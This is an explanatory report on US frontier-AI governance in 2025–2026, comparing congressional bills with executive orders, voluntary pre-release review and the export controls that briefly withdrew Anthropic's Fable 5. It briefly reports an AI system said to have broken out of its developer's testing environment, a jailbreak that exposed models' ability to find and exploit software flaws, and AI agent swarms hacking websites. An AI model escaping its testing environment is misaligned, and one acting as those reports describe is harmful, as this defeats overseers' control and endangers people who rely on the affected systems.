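# Will Congress Decide How the United States Governs AI?

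## How federal AI policy is made

Congress, which consists of the House of Representatives and the Senate, makes federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) by passing statutes. The president and the agencies under the president make it by issuing orders, writing rules and reaching agreements with companies. Since 2025, the president and these agencies have made most federal policy on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, while bills from both parties have remained pending in Congress. A statute is much harder to make or undo than a president's order.

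### How a bill becomes law

Each Congress lasts two years. The 119th began in January 2025 and ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. A sponsor who wants to try again has to introduce a new bill and start over.

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the usual stages. Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. The bill then goes to the committee that handles its subject, whose chair decides whether to act on it. Committees receive far more bills than they can take up. AI alone accounted for dozens by September 2026, as Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). If the chair picks a bill, the committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting at which members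 vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Every chair belongs to the majority party. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford noted in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), so the committees will soon have new chairs.

In the House, the majority party's leaders choose which bills reach the floor. Most go through "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. For other bills, the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, sets the terms of debate, and a simple majority is enough to pass the bill. Leaders can also leave a bill off the schedule. In September 2026 some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controlled the schedule, to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As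 AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

Senate rules do not let a simple majority end debate on most bills, so opponents can filibuster, which means prolonging debate, or threatening to, in order to prevent a final vote. Supporters can try to end the debate with a cloture motion, which 16 senators must sign. The Senate votes on the motion two days of session later, and if three-fifths agree (usually 60 of the 100 senators), at most 30 more hours of consideration follow. The final vote on the bill needs only a simple majority. Senators can also filibuster the motion to bring up a bill, so a contested bill may need 60 votes twice. Neither party has held 60 seats in this Congress, so a contested AI bill needs votes from both.

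The Senate can take up a bill at once by unanimous consent, but a single objection stops this. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Senate can also use budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass tax and spending measures. Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a reconciliation bill in 2025, but the Senate voted the moratorium down 99–1 (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026).

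Both chambers must then agree on identical text, either by trading amendments or by sending negotiators to a conference committee. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, and Congress rarely manages it. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress usually has to accommodate the president's position before a bill reaches the president. An AI statute limiting President Trump's powers would therefore need either his signature or very large bipartisan majorities.

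The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, of which fewer than 30 had been enacted by May 2025. Nearly half of those enacted were provisions inside spending bills or the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Lawmakers attach unrelated measures to the NDAA because it nearly always passes.

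### Statutes, rules, orders and agreements

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it can bind | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president, or Congress alone over a veto | Companies, agencies and the president | Another statute, or a court that finds it unconstitutional |
| Agency rule | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | Anyone the statute lets the agency regulate | Usually a new rulemaking; also a statute or a court |
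| Executive order | The president alone | Federal agencies, and companies only where the president already has legal power over them | A new order; also a court and, in most cases, a statute |
| Voluntary agreement | A company and the government | Nobody, as a matter of law | Either side, by walking away |

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to federal agencies. Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders* that it has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. It stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it without a vote in Congress. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked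 Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in 2009.

A president also cannot order agencies to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, according to a Harvard Kennedy School explainer. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models faced this limit when it called for a clearinghouse for information about AI-related security flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order relied on existing appropriations, which left it unclear who would pay.

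Agency rules last longer. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes them as regulations with the force and effect of law, which agencies write under authority from Congress. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must generally publish its proposal, take public comments and respond to them, state its legal basis, and wait 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect, according to the Office of the Federal Register. Repeal generally requires the same steps, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), which cites a 2015 Supreme Court decision. A new president may therefore need months or years to remove a rule. But an agency needs authority from a statute to write a rule, and no statute gives any agency general authority over AI models. Agencies can only apply their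 existing powers, such as those over consumer fraud, to the parts of AI that those powers cover.

Voluntary agreements are the quickest to make but have the least legal force. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service observed that these agreements left out other frontier AI companies and did not provide for public transparency about the testing. The June 2026 order also takes a voluntary approach, asking companies to submit models for review before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes its clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance" or permitting scheme.

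Lawyers at Lathrop GPM warned clients that the voluntary review could become a de facto requirement. The administration has also acted more forcefully outside the review, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service noted in July. A company that knows the government can do this has reasons to cooperate that aren't in the agreement it signs.

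### Three things a statute could do

Congress could shape AI governance by imposing binding duties on companies, giving a government office authority and money, or limiting how the president may use other powers. A bill can do any one of these without the others, so passing an AI law would not by itself settle who governs AI.

When most people talk about regulating AI, they mean binding duties. A statute can require a company to test a model, report the results or get approval before release, and it can attach penalties. For example, Hashim and colleagues reported that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The AI laws Congress has passed instead mostly fund research or set rules for how federal agencies use AI.

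The Congressional Research Service considers the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 the broadest of these laws. The act mainly set up offices, including one in the White House to support federal AI work. It also created an advisory committee and codified the American AI Initiative, writing an existing presidential policy into statute so that only another statute could abolish it. Several proposals from 2026 follow this pattern. A bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would codify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the Center), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI. Jung describes the Center's task under the bill as helping agencies develop voluntary best practices. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports on a bipartisan House draft that would also codify existing programs.

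An office created by statute can still be weak, because Congress normally authorizes programs and funds them separately. An authorization permits a program and may name a sum, but an appropriation supplies the money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directed science agencies, including the National Science Foundation, to support AI research and standards. In 2025 the president proposed cutting the foundation's $9.06 billion budget by $4.70 billion. Congress could make that cut by appropriating less, without changing the 2022 act.

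Limits on the president are the least familiar of these tools. Congress can write an executive policy into law, so that later presidents must keep it, or replace it with a different one. Richards cites sanctions on Russia, which began as executive orders. Congress put them into statute, and a president who wants to end them must now follow the statute's procedure. Congress can also refuse to fund what a president orders. For decades its spending laws barred the use of funds for an office that President Franklin Roosevelt had provided for by order in 1943. But Congress cannot override an order that rests on powers the Constitution gives to the president alone, and a president can veto a bill that repeals an order he wants to keep. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders.

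If Congress made the Center permanent by law and did nothing else, the Center would probably outlast this administration, but companies would have no obligations to it. If Congress instead required companies to report their safety tests but left the president's emergency and defense powers unchanged, the White House might still decide whether a dangerous model could be released.

### The position at the end of 2025

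The first broad federal attempt to regulate frontier models was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order covers subjects ranging from immigration to biological security (Federal Register, 2023). Its strongest provision, section 4.2, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks. Companies had to report their training plans and how they protected them, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior.

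Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that several later bills have used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report them too. At full speed, a cluster of that capacity would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days. Under Section 4.2, officials could require information but could not block a model's release.

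Biden based these reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry toward national defense needs. Critics thought he had stretched the law. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, argued in a brief that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises, and that parts of the AI order exceeded Biden's statutory authority, a doubt that a law written for AI would have removed.

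Trump revoked the order before the courts settled the argument. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, he signed the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda, including Biden's AI order. Congress had no vote on the revocation, but it received a letter about it in March under national emergency laws, because Biden's order had amended an older emergency declaration.

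Three days after the revocation, Trump issued a replacement order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that made "global AI dominance" the goal. He told White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that goal, so far as the law allowed. By April the White House budget office had replaced its guidance on how agencies use AI. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, promising to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

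Congress did not replace the order with a general AI law. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service found no federal law that established broad authority to regulate AI or prohibited its use, and a year later Lathrop GPM wrote that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. State legislatures were much more active, and by late April 2025 at least 48 of them had considered more than 1,000 bills mentioning AI in that year's sessions. In December Trump signed an order directed against state regulation. At the end of 2025, frontier developers were subject to state laws and any older federal laws that applied, but had no general federal duty to report on their models, test them or seek approval for them.

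### Main dates

- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's AI order.
- **January 23, 2025:** Trump orders a review of everything agencies did under it.
- **July 1, 2025:** The Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws, 99–1.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI regulation.
- **March 2026:** The White House asks Congress to override "undue" state AI laws, as Jung recounts.
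- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs an order creating voluntary pre-release review.
- **June 4, 2026:** Kelley reports the bipartisan House draft.
- **September 29, 2026:** AI executives sign a safety accord with Trump, as Lau and colleagues report.
- **October 2026:** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) to coordinate AI policy.
- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats win control of the next Congress.
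- **December 4, 2026:** Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills, one of them bipartisan.

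## The case that Congress will write the lasting rules

People who expect Congress to settle AI policy usually also think it should. They say no other body can make the rules last or give an agency the money and powers to enforce them. They expect Congress to act because AI worries voters, some AI companies have asked for regulation, and a series of security incidents has made delay harder to defend. This prediction doesn't follow from the claim that Congress should write the rules, and the evidence for it is weaker.

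### Rules that outlast an administration

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have made the best-known case for a statute. On June 4, 2026, they released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment. In a Bloomberg Government op-ed published the same day, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they wrote that AI policy will last only "if it's written by both parties". They argued that the rules must be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities" because the technology will affect the economy and national security for decades.

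They want to avoid reversals like Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but a party that had fought it could still try to repeal it after winning an election. Neither party would have much reason to repeal a law that both had written.

Three Republicans and three Democrats, including its two authors, backed the draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July the same six introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. One of them, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the country needed a bill "that can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

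Support from six members doesn't amount to support from both parties, however. The legal researcher Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, noted that neither author of the draft appeared to have the backing of party leaders. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reported that the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of those co-chairs, Ted Lieu, had previously led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. By September the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), though this fell short of endorsing the bill.

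Trahan doesn't want every detail to last. She described the draft to Hendrix as "an opening bid" and defended a clause that would end its override of state laws in December 2029, which would force Congress to return to the subject. She contrasted this with Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post, which Congress passed without requiring itself to check whether it was working. On this view, the offices, reporting duties and audits should be permanent, and Congress should keep revising the rest. Bullock feared that Congress might not make those revisions. Federal laws have proved much harder to pass than state ones, he wrote, so the draft could lock in a framework that was good by 2026 standards but inadequate for later systems.

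### Capacity takes years to build

Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, has a different reason for wanting Congress to act soon. His argument has five steps:

1. AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, the government may have to intervene heavily.
3. That work will almost certainly fall to the federal government, which has far more money and expertise than any state and is the only body that can realistically take on complex national security projects.
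4. An agency can't learn to do such work in days or even months.
5. The federal government should therefore start building the expertise now.

Winter and Bullock (2026) had developed the fourth step at greater length in April, in *Radical Optionality*. They wrote that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible, lawful powers, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They therefore advised governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. They argued that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless could be worth the expense, given how much is at stake.

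The argument depends only on dangerous AI being a real possibility, even an unlikely one, because preparing for it mainly costs public money. Someone who thinks such systems won't arrive for generations can still reject the argument. A libertarian might accept the possibility and still object that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. In a shorter essay for the newsletter AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) conceded that he couldn't rule out abuse, but replied that if rapid progress in AI caused public demand for regulation to surge, companies themselves might prefer a government able to regulate competently and in a targeted way.

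The five steps point to the federal government but not specifically to Congress, since a president can also tell agencies to hire experts and test models. Bullock argues that only Congress can supply the resources and the legal structure, and he uses audits as an example. An Illinois law will require audits of frontier developers, but the developers will pay their own auditors, and the law doesn't explicitly empower any state agency to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being easy on their clients. Under the House draft, a federal agency could license auditors and write rules on their conflicts of interest.

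Conservatives have made a similar point about staffing. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, federal pay tops out at about $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even median AI talent, and hiring is slow. The institute also noted that no statute authorizes the Center, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who backed the House draft, said he was already seeking more money for the Center in the 2027 spending bills.

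The effect of new powers would also depend on officials' willingness to use them. Bullock acknowledged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the new programs, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. He thought the powers would still be worth having because they would be ready if a later incident changed minds. But he opposed the draft because he judged that its broad preemption of state laws would do more harm than the federal framework would do good. He wanted Congress to pass a similar bill with narrower preemption.

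### Improvised powers and due process

Bullock also thinks companies should prefer a statute to the alternative he expects, which is case-by-case action by national security officials. His main example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. He objected that the department had relied on legally questionable powers not designed for frontier AI, and that it had denied Anthropic due process, such as notice and a chance to contest the decision. He took no position on whether the department was right about the danger.

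Some senators agreed. In a letter that the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) published in August, they wrote that "even justifiable interventions can create broader harm" if the government's standards are opaque, ad hoc or unpredictable. They noted that the department and Anthropic had settled the matter outside public view. Trahan similarly wanted Commerce to handle AI safety, because the public can follow its work more easily than that of the national security agencies.

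A statute could require the government to give its reasons, meet deadlines and allow appeals. But these requirements would protect a company only if they applied to the power officials used. An audit law that didn't cover export controls would not prevent a repeat of the June episode.

### Mythos and the mood in Congress

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that would have given American AI companies largely free rein. On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an extraordinary ability to find flaws in software, and gave access only to a small group of partners. GZERO Media (2026) described the shock that followed in the United States and abroad. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reported that Congress had paid little attention to AI since a series of closed Senate briefings in the previous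 Congress, and credited Mythos with renewing its interest. Steidler (2026), in *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, called the model "essential to understanding the need for legislation".

Trahan is the clearest case of a lawmaker whose position changed. Bullock wrote that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan said that Mythos's cyber capabilities had persuaded her to support one. She told Hendrix that the model had shown "in an instant" that AI carries enormous risk. Mythos therefore helps explain why a Democrat accepted a compromise on state laws, but not why Obernolte wanted a federal bill, since he already wanted one before Mythos.

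Other members had a wider range of worries. At a House subcommittee roundtable nine days after the announcement, lawmakers from both parties described their fears about AI (Office of Rep. Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). One Democrat worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. One Republican asked about pornographic images made with a person's likeness, and another feared that a model's moral judgments might stop US forces from taking lethal action. These concerns had little to do with finding software flaws, and a bill written for one of them might not address the others.

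When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in July, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten human existence.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, used that moment to press congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, first introduced in 2025, to create an Energy Department program to test advanced AI. In a letter obtained by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing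 informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it and firm it up". Much like Obernolte and Trahan, he wanted the law to require something that officials now do by choice.

The senators didn't get their vote before the election recess. At a Senate hearing two weeks after the letter, Hawley called for new AI regulation and promoted a forthcoming bill on companies' liability for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his position as at odds with the White House and much of his own party. Since April, more lawmakers have wanted to do something about frontier AI, but they haven't agreed on which bill to support.

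### Public opinion

Voters' support for regulation is easier to show. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91 percent of Americans said it was important that the United States "establish guardrails for AI systems", with 74 percent choosing "very important" and 17 percent "somewhat important". The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

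This support predates Mythos. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of adults, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, before the Mythos announcement, and 65 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

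Later polls asked about the urgency of regulation and about particular measures. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported on a poll for Fox News, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on one by AP-NORC. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) and *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) covered mandatory reviews and the power to stop a model.

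| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, reported by Balara | Registered voters; published May 28, 2026 | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters; June 10–11, 2026 | Should review be required or voluntary? | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults; published July 13, 2026 | Should the federal government have authority to block a risky system? | 80% in favor |
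| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults; September 24–27, 2026 | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development? | 86% in favor, 9% opposed |
| AP-NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders | US adults; published October 8, 2026 | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very |

Some of the most lopsided poll results are partly due to how the questions were worded. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, also asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, and they chose standards by 78 percent to 8. But the first option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the second placed all responsibility on users, which few people would choose. The institute's question about required versus voluntary review is more useful because the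 White House and the bills' sponsors actually disagree on that issue.

But none of the questions in the table asked whether Congress or the president should act. A voter who wants guardrails might be satisfied with an executive order or a strong state law. Voters also have no obvious party to reward. Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, although 67 percent disapproved of Trump's performance on it. A member of Congress could read these polls and still doubt that supporting or ignoring an AI bill would decide an election.

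### What the companies have asked for

By mid-September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were publicly asking for regulation, but Trump and Congress were in no hurry to provide it, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Some executives wanted AI development to slow down so that government rules could catch up. In a social media post quoted by Solender, Trump asked incredulously when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

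In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow work on the most advanced models and called for stricter safeguards. By December he wanted to "pace the frontier in democracies with strong regulation", as reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). He also wanted to slow China through measures such as chip export controls, and said he would accept a verifiable pause only if it was global and included China. He promised to campaign for strong state and federal guardrails, so he is not relying on Congress alone.

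Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, with Anthropic spending $1.6 million, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the Obernolte–Trahan draft. The draft would appeal to large developers because it would replace several states' rules on model development with one national standard.

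On September 29, two weeks after the calls for regulation, the executives agreed with Trump on voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments of their models and stricter internal controls. Claims Journal reported that these came in place of new federal rules. The agreement gave Republicans who didn't want to legislate a reason to wait, though it doesn't prove that the executives were insincere.

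Company support may even count against a bill. In Verasight's poll, 43 percent of adults thought regulations drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they would mainly protect the public. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, replied to Amodei in December that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who pass them, and that he didn't think Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it."

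### The privacy precedent

Federal privacy legislation shows that public demand does not always produce a statute. Americans have long told pollsters that they want more control over their personal data, and members of both parties have proposed bills to provide it. In 2022 a House committee approved one of these bills by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it, partly because Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger law. Axios reported in spring 2026 that House Republicans were still unveiling privacy bills and planned to turn to AI next. Trahan told Hendrix that Congress had been "talking about it for years" without passing anything. She thinks the same gridlock let social media companies set their own rules.

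AI bills have the same weaknesses. Most voters support the general aim, few are likely to base their vote on it, and the sponsors disagree with their allies about state law.

Supporters of AI legislation reply that privacy never had a shock like Mythos. People lose their privacy gradually, so no single event forces a vote. A security shock can make politicians see delay as riskier than action. Solender pointed out that crises are now the most common occasion for the parties to cooperate, and cited three laws from the Congress that followed the COVID-19 pandemic's first year and the January 6 attack: a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law for semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades.

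The gun law is the best comparison with AI. The other two laws mainly spent money, which lets members bring benefits home to their districts, while an AI law would impose duties on powerful companies. Like AI regulation, gun control had been popular but stalled in Congress for years. Congress then passed a modest bill about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. So a shock can break this kind of deadlock, although the resulting law may be much narrower than its supporters wanted.

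President Biden supported and signed all three of those laws. Trump has called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax and has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The timing is different too. Eight months after the Mythos announcement, Congress hadn't passed any of the main frontier AI bills, whereas the Commerce Department had acted against Fable in June without needing a new law.

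## The case that the White House will set the rules

While the frontier AI bills waited in Congress, the executive branch set up a pre-release review, made Anthropic withdraw its best models for almost three weeks, and got six companies to promise outside audits. People who expect the White House to set the rules cite this record as evidence that executive action already governs frontier AI, and they think Congress will at most write parts of it into law. Transformer's June article *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* went further, arguing that a company now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model.

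### Why the administration prefers to act alone

On September 29, 2026, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump has been more concerned with competition. In May he told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026).

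Executive action is also fast. The Commerce Department's letter about Anthropic's models reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and Anthropic shut off access that evening. Officials changed course quickly too, loosening the restrictions two weeks later and dropping them four days after that.

Congress could give an agency some of the same flexibility by passing a law that sets a goal and leaves the details to regulators. But writing binding rules under such a law can take months, and frontier developers now release new models more often than that. An official who wants to stop a particular release will therefore usually prefer to send the developer a letter.

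### The June order and the draft Trump rejected

Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on May 21, with technology executives present. He canceled hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft would have given the government access to advanced models 90 days before release. The version he signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

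Accounts differ on how much stronger the draft was. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* described the 90 days of access as a requirement, while The Washington Times (2026) and Fortune called the draft voluntary. WIRED also found few substantive changes apart from the shorter window, so the longer window seems to be the main thing Trump gave up. Two officials told WIRED that senior aides had persuaded him he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely.

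The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, works with other agencies to develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The agencies set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".
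3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

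Because the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, the government may see it well over a month before the public does. The review also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

The order cites only the president's general authority under "the Constitution and the laws" as its legal basis. It doesn't need more, because it instructs agencies and makes only requests that companies can refuse. By contrast, the reporting that Biden required of companies had to rest on the Defense Production Act. Section 3(c) rules out reading the review as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and another clause prevents anyone from suing the government to enforce the order.

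Like Lathrop GPM, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that the program might not stay voluntary in practice. The firm also noted that Trump had put an intelligence agency in charge of judging commercial products. Because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, and the public can't comment on the criteria as it could on an ordinary federal standard.

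### Export controls on Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, was built on Mythos 5, a more capable cybersecurity system, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a license for something it could previously export freely. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department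 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The letter rested on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared its models could reach such users, as Dawn reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

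Press reports cited by Mayer Brown traced the decision to a warning from another American company. Researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards (a jailbreak), which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that a "narrow potential jailbreak" didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the company also said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. A cybersecurity researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* thought the testers had merely asked the model what ordinary defenders would ask. The government didn't publish its evidence, so it is hard to tell whether the danger justified a worldwide shutdown.

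Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and the two sides negotiated. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 restricted. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both. In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, he said he had done so after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactive work on security problems. Fable returned on July 1. In 18 days, the department had obtained commitments that no AI statute required.

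### How a voluntary review came to work like an approval

Before sending the June 12 letter, officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official whose account Transformer cited. With the letter, the government used a power that didn't require the company's agreement.

Two weeks later, another developer took a different course. On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the Mythos restrictions, it announced that it had previewed its next models for the government. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown's account, which doesn't name the company, quotes it calling this a "short-term step" and the best way to reach a broader release within weeks. The company was doing roughly what the June order described before the agencies had finished designing the program.

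Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, explicitly connected the two powers when he testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the pathway in the June order, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

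On August 4, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft met officials in Washington to discuss the details of the review. The meeting led to a new voluntary framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Fortune reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only companies that might take part would know its contents.

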